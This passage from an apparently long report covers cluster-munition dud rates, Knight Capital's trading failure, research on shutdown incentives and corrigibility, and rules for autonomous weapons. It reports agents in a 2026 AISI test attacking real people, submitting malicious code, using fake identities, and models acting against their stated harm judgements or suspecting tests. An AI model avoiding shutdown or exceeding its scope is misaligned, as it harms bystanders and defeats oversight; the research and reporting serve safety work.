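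King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, compared Norwegian army tests with three sites in southern Lebanon where Israel had fired M85s in 2006:

| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, first site | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, second site | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
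| Lebanon, third site | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The overall failure rate in the tests was 1.11%, so the bomblets failed about ten times as often in Lebanon. King and colleagues estimated how many bomblets had fallen by searching for empty shells and other debris. They left out shells that had failed to open properly. Including those would have doubled the rate at the third site to 25%.

The choice of sites could exaggerate the difference. Clearance teams recorded places where they found duds, and at a failure rate of 1.11%, more than half of all shells would leave none. The sites therefore can't be used to estimate the average failure rate for the whole war. But site selection alone is a poor explanation for 17 duds among 147 bomblets, when one or two would be expected at the test rate.

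**A rarely tested backup.** An M85 bomblet should explode on impact. If it doesn't, a backup burning delay should set it off 15 seconds after it armed, which is usually 5 to 7 seconds after landing. The Norwegian army fired 9,408 bomblets onto hard gravel, where the impact fuse nearly always works, so only 35 armed bomblets failed to explode on impact and needed the backup. It set off 26 of them and failed on nine.

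The test used 9,408 bomblets but in effect tested only 35 self-destruct devices, of which 74% worked (95% confidence interval about 57% to 88%). Without this backup, the overall failure rate would have been 1.38% instead of 1.11%, so the good result came almost entirely from the impact fuse.

Testers could have learned far more about the backup by disabling the impact fuse on a few hundred bomblets. The same applies to a driverless car with an emergency brake that acts only if the main brake fails. That might happen only a handful of times in millions of ordinary miles, so engineers have to disable the main brake somewhere safe to find out whether the backup works.

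The backup self-destruct device uses the same detonator as the impact fuse, and neither can work until a slide inside the bomblet moves into the armed position. If the slide sticks, both fail, even if the self-destruct device's own delay works. This had happened to 95 of the 104 duds in Norway.

In Lebanon, about half of the duds were fully armed, so both the impact fuse and the backup had failed on roughly 5% of all bomblets. In Norway, that figure was 0.1%. A failed detonator would explain some of these cases, because it disables both mechanisms. In others, King and colleagues found that the delay had burned without setting off the bomblet.

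Rougher treatment can make more bomblets fail. The slide needs the shell's spin to move, but too much spin damages the fuse. Higher propellant charges spin the shell faster, which fits the higher failure rate in the second row of the table. Israel may have used higher charges than Norway did, but nobody outside its army knows. Bomblets also collide as they leave the shell, and their stabilizing ribbons can catch in trees. The Israeli bomblets dated from 1990, earlier than the Norwegian ones, but the researchers doubted that age had made much difference.

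These causes don't fully account for a tenfold gap. The ground in Lebanon was mostly hard, the weather was good, and professional soldiers fired the shells under little pressure. King and colleagues considered these conditions favourable and expected worse results from old shells fired into mud or thick vegetation.

### What the manufacturer and the users replied

IMI maintained that fewer than 1% of M85s became duds, according to Ynetnews' *IDF to halt use of US cluster bombs*. In the same article, Israeli defence officials disputed the United Nations' estimates for all cluster munitions used in the war and put the failure rate below 15%. They blamed old American stock and said Israel was switching to the M85 to fix the problem.

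The officials were probably right about the American bomblets, which had no self-destruct device and failed significantly more often than the M85. But their reply doesn't explain the duds that the researchers identified as M85s at the three sites. Israel had in effect chosen a better bomblet based on a test figure that its own use of the weapon had already contradicted.

IMI also cited a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only armed duds. The roughly 5% in Lebanon was more than 80 times higher. Leaving out unarmed duds assumes that they are harmless. The Norwegian researchers tested this by putting unarmed duds in cement mixers to imitate rough handling. They expected no explosions, but 18 of 93 unarmed M85s blew up. A bomblet whose arming sequence has stopped partway is at best temporarily disengaged, because a knock can restart the sequence.

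One of the study's publishers, Norwegian People's Aid, had an interest in the result because it clears unexploded weapons and campaigned for a ban on cluster munitions. But the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment co-operated on the study, and Norway's army owned M85s. The Norwegian government had set a limit of 1% and extended a moratorium on using M85s after the test result of 1.11%.

The argument has resumed because Lithuania has left the treaty banning cluster munitions, and supporters of the weapons say that newer safety mechanisms have reduced the danger. The treaty still has 112 member states, not including Israel, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). The Monitor reports that Elbit Systems bought IMI in 2018 and said it would stop making cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), published with the reissued M85 study, rejects the idea that any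 bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. It adds that even a 1% rate would have left about 40,000 duds in southern Lebanon, because the armies fired so many bomblets.

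## What changes when the system is a learning software agent?

A software agent acts at computer speed, so it can do enormous damage before anyone works out what is wrong. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes this way, even though its software was not a learned agent. A learned agent may also act to prevent people from stopping it if being stopped lowers the score it was trained to raise.

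### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight's trading program, SMARS, split customers' share orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated the failure, and its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces it to Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers.

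Power Peg relied on a counter to stop it trading once it had filled a customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg without a working counter. In response to 212 customer orders, it sent millions of its own and traded 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and owed about $3.15 billion of other shares it had sold without owning.

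Knight had several chances to prevent this or cut it short. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but they weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit wasn't connected to the program sending the orders. At the average pace that morning, an automatic block at $2 million would have acted within a second.

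Engineers looked for the fault while SMARS went on trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers then began running Power Peg too, which in effect switched them to a backup that nobody had tested for years.

SEC Rule 15c3-5, in force since 2011, requires brokers to have controls that block orders if they exceed preset financial limits or look mistaken or duplicated. Brokers must review these controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. The SEC found that Knight had broken the rule and had also needed "clear guidance for its technology personnel as to when to disconnect". Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first under the rule (SEC, 2013).

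### Why a learned agent might avoid a stop

SMARS would have stopped as soon as someone disconnected it, because the program had no code for responding to disconnection. A learned agent may have an incentive to interfere with being disconnected.

Suppose the pharmacy uses an agent to order its stock, and training has taught the agent to maximize points, with one point for each order filled. The agent expects to earn ten more points today if it isn't stopped, and it estimates a 20% chance of being stopped, which lowers its expected score by two points. If it could give up one point to disable the stop, the plan with the highest expected score would include doing so. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the agent doesn't need a survival instinct to choose this plan.

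An agent can also have an incentive to get itself stopped. If it expects to lose five points on orders it can't fill, a stop that leaves its score unchanged saves it five points, so its best plan may be to provoke one.

These sums describe an ideal maximizer, which a real language model isn't. In experiments, language models have often accepted shutdown but sometimes interfered with it to finish a task, and how often they interfered has depended heavily on the wording of their instructions.

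*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways of removing an agent's incentive to avoid being stopped: making it uncertain about its goal, making it ignore the possibility of being stopped, and making it indifferent to whether it is stopped.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied the approach based on uncertainty. Its agent tries to do what a person values but isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it.

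Suppose the pharmacy's agent is considering a bulk order of vaccine. It estimates a 60% chance that the order is worth +10 to the pharmacist and a 40% chance that it is worth −20 because the vaccine will expire unused.

- order at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switch off: 0
- wait for a perfect judge: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the pharmacist blocks the order only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

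An agent that is certain its order is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for approval, even from a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly blocks one good order in ten, waiting is worth only 9 on average, so the agent does better by bypassing the switch.

Most cases lie between these two. Let p be the agent's confidence that the order is good, and let e be the probability that the judge errs, which is the same for good and bad orders. Waiting is then worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e.

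| Agent's confidence that the order is good | Order at once | Wait for a perfect judge | Judge's error rate above which waiting is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that becomes more confident as it learns will accept correction only from better and better judges. Sometimes that is right. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But an agent that is 99% sure and wrong would also refuse correction from a competent pharmacist.

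Designers could make the agent less confident than its evidence warrants, but it would then be less useful. In the paper's simulations, the agent was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its value more when it had more actions to choose from.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objected that the result depends on the programmers describing the possible goals correctly. If they leave the pharmacist's real goal off the list, the agent may become certain of a wrong one and stop treating the pharmacist's commands as information. Carey showed that errors of this general kind can remove the incentive to obey, and argued for systems that would still shut down as long as one small, verified module worked. The Simplex architecture depends on a small verified part for the same reason.

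A perfectly rational user may also lack information. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), an agent has code for deleting files that works on only one version of an operating system. The agent knows which version the code needs, while the user knows which version the computer runs. Since neither knows both, the agent sometimes does better by not waiting for the user's decision. This limits what an off switch can achieve when it conveys only a yes or no. Letting the agent explain what it knows would presumably help, if the explanation is honest.

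*Human Control* (2023) proves that an uncertain agent of this kind will shut down when it should if four conditions hold. Two of them are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. The second would fail if a pharmacist stopped the agent because of a phone call it didn't know about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent with another source of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide whether to act.

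Some researchers consider the freedom to disobey an advantage. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result that an agent can serve an imperfectly rational person better by acting on their inferred preferences than by following their literal instructions. This is a good argument when the agent's inferences are sound, but an off switch is mainly for agents that infer badly, and an agent can't be relied on to know whether it does.

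### Learning that ignores interruptions

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how an agent could keep learning while people interrupt it, without learning to prevent or seek the interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that, under their criterion, the agent must still learn behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

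Whether an agent meets this can depend on one detail of how it learns. Suppose a delivery drone scores 10 for taking a short route and 8 for a long one. Halfway along the short route, a supervisor orders it home on half of its flights, which scores 0. Two standard learning methods value the short route differently:

- Sarsa uses the action that the drone actually takes next. It values the short route at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the drone learns to take the long route and thereby avoids the supervisor.
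- Q-learning uses the best action available next, whether or not the drone takes it. It values the short route at 10, so the drone keeps using it and the supervisor can keep interrupting.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that Sarsa needs only a small change. The proof for Q-learning assumes that the agent explores enough and that the supervisor doesn't interrupt it all the time.

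The drawback is that the drone learns nothing from being interrupted. If the supervisor orders it home because the short route crosses a school playground, it will take the same route on its next flight. The agent in the off-switch game would treat the order as evidence that the route was bad.

The proof also covers only what an agent learns from its own interruptions. A language model is trained on a lot of text about off switches before anyone interrupts it, and companies generally train these models by methods other than Q-learning.

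### Corrigibility

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, despite the usual incentives to resist. They wanted an agent that would shut down when someone pressed a button, would not prevent or cause the button press, and would build the same behaviour into any new program it created. The agent should otherwise do its job normally.

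Writing down a goal with all these properties is surprisingly hard. Suppose the ordering agent scores 10 for finishing its work and 2 for shutting down when told. It has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the designers raise the score for shutting down to 15, it has a reason to get the button pressed. If shutting down scores exactly 10, the agent is indifferent, so the designers could add a bonus of 8 to the original score. But if the score for the work rises to 11, shutting down with the same bonus scores one point less than working, so the bonus has to change with the agent's own estimates.

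A perfectly adjusted bonus makes the agent indifferent to whether the button is pressed, so it has no reason to block the button. But it also has no reason to repair a broken button or spend effort adding one to a program it writes. Soares and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet shown that any proposal met all of their requirements.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley later made the difficulty more precise with theorems showing that agents that satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press of the shutdown button, even when they must give something up to do so. Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between outcomes in which they run for the same length of time. Trained this way, the ordering agent would prefer filling ten orders by noon to filling nine by noon, but would have no preference between stopping at noon and running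 until evening.

Having no preference differs from being indifferent. If an agent is exactly indifferent between the two stopping times, one extra order in the evening gives it a reason to block a noon shutdown, whereas an agent with no preference between them would still have none. The main doubt is whether training can give a capable model this unusual pattern of preferences and preserve it while also teaching the model to plan well over long periods. Such an agent might also be careless with its off switch, for much the same reason as the indifferent one.

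None of these results yet gives operators a reason to rely on an agent's cooperation, so a stop mechanism that requires it is at best one layer of protection.

### What it takes to stop an agent

Ending the agent's main program may not stop all of its activity, because the agent may have started other programs, scheduled tasks for later or rented computers elsewhere. If the agent can run programs only inside one closed-off part of a computer, the operators can shut down that part without finding each program.

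The operators also have to revoke the agent's credentials (the passwords and access keys that let it use other systems), because a key the agent copied still works after the agent is shut down. Keys that expire limit the damage even if nobody cancels them. If a key lasts 15 minutes and a person must approve each renewal, a forgotten copy works for at most 15 minutes. Accounts that the agent opened for itself are harder to deal with, because nobody has a record of them.

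A spending cap has to block a payment before it goes out, and it has to count money the agent has committed as well as money it has spent. Knight's position limits did not count outstanding orders. Suppose an agent places a hundred $50 orders a second and each confirmation takes ten seconds. A cap that counts only confirmed orders will miss the first $50,000. All copies of the agent should also share one cap, since 20 copies with a limit of $500 each can spend $10,000.

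After a system is disconnected, someone has to deal with its unfinished work. Disconnecting SMARS kept Knight's positions from growing, but Knight still had to unwind billions of dollars of unwanted positions, and its loss came from those positions.

Designers can make an interrupted job easier to clean up by choosing the order of its steps. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new system. If it copies each record, checks the copy and only then deletes the original, somebody can stop it at any moment without losing a record. If it deleted each original before saving the copy, a badly timed stop could destroy a patient's record. A log of completed steps shows where to resume or what to reverse. Irreversible steps, such as sending an email or a payment, belong at the end and may warrant a person's approval.

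These requirements can conflict. Cutting off an agent's access immediately protects other people but may interrupt it halfway through changing a file. An ordinary stop could let the agent finish its current step within a time limit, while an emergency stop would cut off access at once. The people on duty need to know in advance which to use, because deciding during a failure delays the stop, and Knight was losing about $10 million a minute during its failure.

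### When a test reaches real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had to stop its own agents in July 2026. It had set them the puzzle of finding a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave them access to the real internet and switched off the filters their developers use to prevent cyberattacks.

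According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being vigilant.

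The actions began on 25 July, but AISI didn't discover them until 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual network traffic. AISI had no run-time monitor designed for the test. After the discovery, it ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Ending a single run wouldn't have removed everything it left behind, because one agent had posted public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. AISI had to work with GitHub, which hosted the project, to clean up.

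AISI attributed the behaviour partly to its own test design. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the permitted scope. But agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had what they needed, so the mistake can't fully explain the behaviour.

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation without internet access and added more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all this evidence, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every replay, although when asked directly it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

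Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm and then act as if the answer were different. This is a problem for the theory behind the off-switch game, in which an agent's beliefs about harm determine what it does. Because an agent's answers to questions about stopping may not predict its behavior, testers have to try stopping it in the middle of a difficult task to find out whether it will stop.

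AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By then it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced monitoring during each run and changed how it designs tests. It now expects testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and it checks that each puzzle can be solved by the intended route. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

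Testers also have to check that a closed environment is closed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left access open. Before each test, an ordinary script could try to reach an outside address, and the test would begin only if the attempt failed.

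Testing in a closed environment makes the results harder to interpret. In later simulated tests by Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it may behave differently on a real network. Newer Anthropic models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that their behaviour was being tested, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement was real.

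A reasonable compromise is to open the environment in stages, much as the F-16 testers began with more reaction time than they expected to need. An agent could start with local copies of the tools it needs, then get access to a short list of real sites that it can read but not post to. A person would approve anything that leaves the environment. This would slow the tests, and they would miss some attacks that depend on speed or on contact with strangers.

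## Who decides that a system is ready, and what do the rules require?

Somebody has to decide whether test results are good enough for a particular use. A few senior Pentagon officials usually decide for an American autonomous weapon, and a government approval authority decides for a new car in Europe. Under the European Union's AI Act, the company that made the software decides in many cases. None of the rules for these decisions sets a maximum overall failure rate, so a lot depends on how well somebody argues from the evidence.

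### A small safety case

A safety case sets out that argument so that others can check it. It states a claim, gives the evidence, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the pharmacy might claim that its drone will hardly ever fall on the town without its parachute open.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The drone rarely falls out of control | 100,000 delivery flights without such a fall |
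| The parachute nearly always opens | 300 test drops without a failure |

By the zero-failure bound, the flights support a fall rate below three in 100,000, and the drops support a parachute failure rate below 1%. The argument's final figure, the product of these two rates, is less than one unprotected fall in about 3.3 million flights.

Once someone has written this down, a reviewer can see that the multiplication assumes independent failures. If 2% of falls have a cause that also disables the parachute, such as a dead battery, the same evidence gives a figure of about one in 1.1 million, which is three times worse.

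### The author wants a yes

The usual objection to safety cases is that the people who write them want the system approved. Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method of hazard analysis, has argued that engineers who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest.

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that those involved in the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway.

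Whoever reviews the case needs independence, the time to read it and the power to refuse it. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, but Haddon-Cave found that the adviser had supported the sign-off without reading the reports.

Another is to make the authors list defeaters, which are reasons why a claim could be false even if the evidence for it is true. A defeater for the parachute claim might be that testers released the drone from a steady hover, whereas a drone that loses a motor will probably spin. The authors then have to test a spinning drone or leave the doubt listed for the reviewer to see. They could still cheat by listing only doubts that they can easily answer.

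UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that Philip Koopman did much to write, combines both replies. It has long lists of hazards and common mistakes that a safety case must address or justify leaving out, but it sets no pass marks. It calls for independent assessment, and for companies to choose measurements that would show, once the system is in use, that a claim was wrong. If the pharmacy claims fewer than three falls in 100,000 flights and has five in the first 20,000, the claim is almost certainly false.

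These measures reduce the bias but don't remove it. A fixed list of tests doesn't avoid the bias either, because somebody chose the tests, and a reviewer can't tell from a pass why those tests should be enough.

### Directive 3000.09's two reviews

The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Department of Defense published the current one in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It doesn't cover mines, unarmed vehicles or cyber weapons, so it doesn't apply to a software agent that breaks into an enemy's network.

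Such a weapon normally needs approval from three officials before formal development begins, and again from three before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
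|---|---|---|
| Human judgement over force | The design allows for it | Demonstrations of the controls, training and doctrine have shown it |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and somebody is monitoring for changes in conditions |
| Testing | A plan for realistic tests exists | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including enemy action |
| Correcting faults | Not on the list | Tests have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
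| Law | Preliminary legal review | Legal review |

Reviewing a weapon before development makes sense because adding a missing stop mechanism is much cheaper at the design stage than after the missile is built.

The directive also requires a weapon to complete each attack within the time and area that its commander intended, or else to end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. Suppose a commander sends a drone to find an enemy radar inside a ten-kilometre square within 30 minutes. If the time runs out, the drone must end the attack or ask an operator whether to continue. If the enemy has jammed its link, it can't reach an operator and must end the attack.

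Testers can check this by letting the time run out or by flying the drone near the boundary in a strong wind. They should also spoof its satellite positioning, because a drone with a false position reading may cross the boundary without detecting that it has. The directive doesn't specify what the drone should do after ending an attack. It might fly home or crash somewhere empty, but if it lands with a live warhead, it has disengaged without deactivating.

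The directive requires tests against adaptive opponents to give "sufficient confidence" but does not quantify it. The under secretary for research is responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive contains none.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons don't need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which are meant to attack only targets that an operator has selected
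- supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or mass attacks, if they fire only at objects and not at people
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, with the same limit
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

Patriot in automatic mode would probably fall into the second group, although it killed three friendly airmen in 2003. The exemption has a rationale, since a crew under mass attack can't select every target by hand. Exempt weapons must still follow the directive's testing rules, but senior officials from outside the programme don't have to review the results.

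The first exemption has become more important as software has begun to propose targets. If an officer approves each proposed target, the weapon that carries out the attack can count as semi-autonomous, even if the officer rejects almost none of the proposals. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes tightening the existing definitions. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the House Armed Services Committee wanted the directive to cover mission planning as well, which a Hudson Institute analyst called a "big change".

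CSIS has the stronger argument, at least for programs that produce long lists of targets. An officer who catches 12 wrong targets out of 40 exercises some judgement, but the quality of the list still depends mostly on the program.

In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials who conduct the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and doesn't require the department to announce it. A waiver removes the senior reviews but not the separate testing rules, so an urgently needed weapon is still supposed to be tested. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has revealed little about how it applies the directive or to which weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often officials have refused a weapon or waived a review.

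### Retesting after a change

After a weapon's first operational test, the directive requires further testing of any change to make sure it hasn't weakened a critical safety feature. The directive describes the weapon by its operating states and a "state transition matrix", which records how the weapon can move between states.

Suppose an interceptor drone has five states: standby, search, track, attack and return. There are 5 × 4 = 20 possible moves between them, though the designers will have blocked some, such as going straight from standby to attack. If a software update adds a sixth state, in which the drone waits on the ground near the enemy, there are 6 × 5 = 30 possible moves. Testers have to find out how the drone behaves in the new state and whether any of the ten new moves gives it an unplanned way to attack. Under the directive, a change to the matrix "may require" a new operational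 test of the whole system.

This method works well for conventional software, but it can miss the effects of retraining. If engineers retrain the drone's vision model on new images, the drone still has five states and the same permitted moves, yet it may now identify different objects as targets. The directive requires "appropriate" testing of such a change and leaves people to judge what that means. A weapon also needs two new senior reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved, but the directive doesn't define "substantially" either.

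Retesting also conflicts with the requirement for quick reprogramming. An opponent may develop a countermeasure in days or weeks. If engineers need two days to write a correction and testers need six weeks to check it, the commander can use a weapon with a known weakness, use an untested correction, or go without the weapon. A sensible compromise is to agree in advance which changes, such as adding a new jamming signal to a library, need only automated tests and which need flight tests.

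### The order to revise the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says earlier administrations imposed "undue bureaucracy" and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment".

The order doesn't say which parts of the directive should change, but it does call for rigorous testing, and it gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days to submit standard test methods for AI. It also brings back robustness, which the department left out of its 2020 principles, and defines it to include performance "outside intended operating conditions". That is more demanding than the principles, which cover only testing within a system's defined uses.

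Another clause requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This protects troops from a supplier that decides to switch off a system during a war. But a manufacturer that discovered a dangerous fault couldn't disable the system either, and would have to persuade the armed forces to do it.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected a week later in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. He warned that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops and civilians, and doubted that anyone could analyse the risks properly in 90 days. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group had any staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

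Gallego argues that an enemy might want an American weapon to cause an accident. If the weapon killed civilians in an allied country, that country might close its bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy might therefore gain more by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into such a mistake than by shooting it down. Testers who only measure whether jamming makes a weapon miss its target would overlook this kind of attack.

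Gallego assumes in the letter that a quick revision would be weak, but the department could have used the 90 days to add test requirements. Still, the order's emphasis on speed was a good reason to ask.

The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, so the January 2023 version is still the latest public one.

### The case for fielding sooner

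Troops who need a weapon can die while they wait for testing to finish. Suppose a system that shoots down attack drones would save two lives a month, and testers want three more months. Six people would die because of the delay. If there is a 20% chance that the system has a serious fault, and the extra tests would find it 80% of the time, the tests have a 16% chance of preventing a disaster. They are then worth the delay only if the fault would kill more than 6/0.16, or about 38 people.

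By that arithmetic, three months is too long a delay to prevent a fault that would kill two people, as the Tornado shootdown did. The delay may be worthwhile if every unit has the same fault and commanders can't withdraw the units quickly. The calculation also leaves out the loss of bases and allies that worries Gallego, and the number for the fault is usually a guess. The White House adds that competitors are fielding their own autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight, so a slow process could leave American forces behind.

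In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the Pentagon's adoption of drones and robots. An internal memo sets 1 October 2027 for the command to begin initial operations, as Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command's mission is to build cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers.

Cheap weapons should make good testing easier. Few programmes can afford to use up 300 expensive missiles in tests, but a programme buying tens of thousands of drones can afford to use up 300 of them. If none failed, the testers would have shown a failure rate below 1%. The argument that fielding weapons quickly requires accepting less evidence is therefore weakest for the weapons that the new command wants most, although it is stronger for rare errors such as attacking a civilian vehicle, because 300 flights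 would reveal very little about those.

### What Congress proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own rules in June 2026, as part of its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by itself. It would also require autonomous weapons to:

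- allow a person to supervise them, and to intervene or end an attack
- have fail-safe mechanisms that permit manual control
- send their controllers adequate monitoring data
- keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

Some of this goes beyond the directive, which covers supervised weapons as one kind of autonomous weapon but doesn't require all autonomous weapons to be supervised. Read literally, both the Senate's list and the "governable" principle might rule out a missile that nobody can recall after launch. Recording the "logic" of a neural network's choice is also difficult. A weapon can store its camera images and software version, which would let investigators rerun the decision, but this may not explain why the network made it.

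The committee urged the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and its Republican majority accepted text that largely followed a Democratic bill. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The incident repository, which would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, may be its most useful proposal. If there are 30 near misses for every attack on the wrong target, investigators could study the causes long before they had enough accidents to compare. But a unit that reports honestly looks worse than one that keeps quiet, the same problem that spoiled California's takeover counts. Congress would need to make sure that reporting a near miss doesn't damage anybody's career. The House Armed Services Committee's draft also included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

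The Senate's draft would require DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions against adaptive opponents. Yet the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The office would then have fewer people to approve test plans and question results independently of the service that wants the weapon. The number of tests wouldn't necessarily fall, because the armed services run most of them. If the office's work shrank in line with its budget, it would review about nine sets of tests a year instead of 26.

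DOT&E also doesn't decide whether the Pentagon fields an autonomous weapon. It has a representative on the working group that supports the senior reviewers, but it isn't one of the reviewers. The reviewers can approve a weapon that DOT&E considers ineffective, much as the Navy certified its mine-clearing package without an operational test.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the final defence bill, negotiated with the House, on 8 December. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has sections on an alternative test pathway for certain programmes, standards for autonomous weapons used against small drones, autonomy requirements for crewless vessels, and DOT&E's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The headings in its research and testing title don't include the Senate's general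 rules for autonomous weapons or the incident repository, although negotiators could have put them in a later title. The bill still needs votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

According to the Institute for Law & AI, Congress used the previous year's defence act to require the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses.

### Approving a driverless car

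Traditional vehicle rules often have a pass mark. A car's brakes, for example, must stop it from a given speed within a given distance. On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted two parallel texts for automated driving that take a different approach, Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. They rely on four kinds of evidence:

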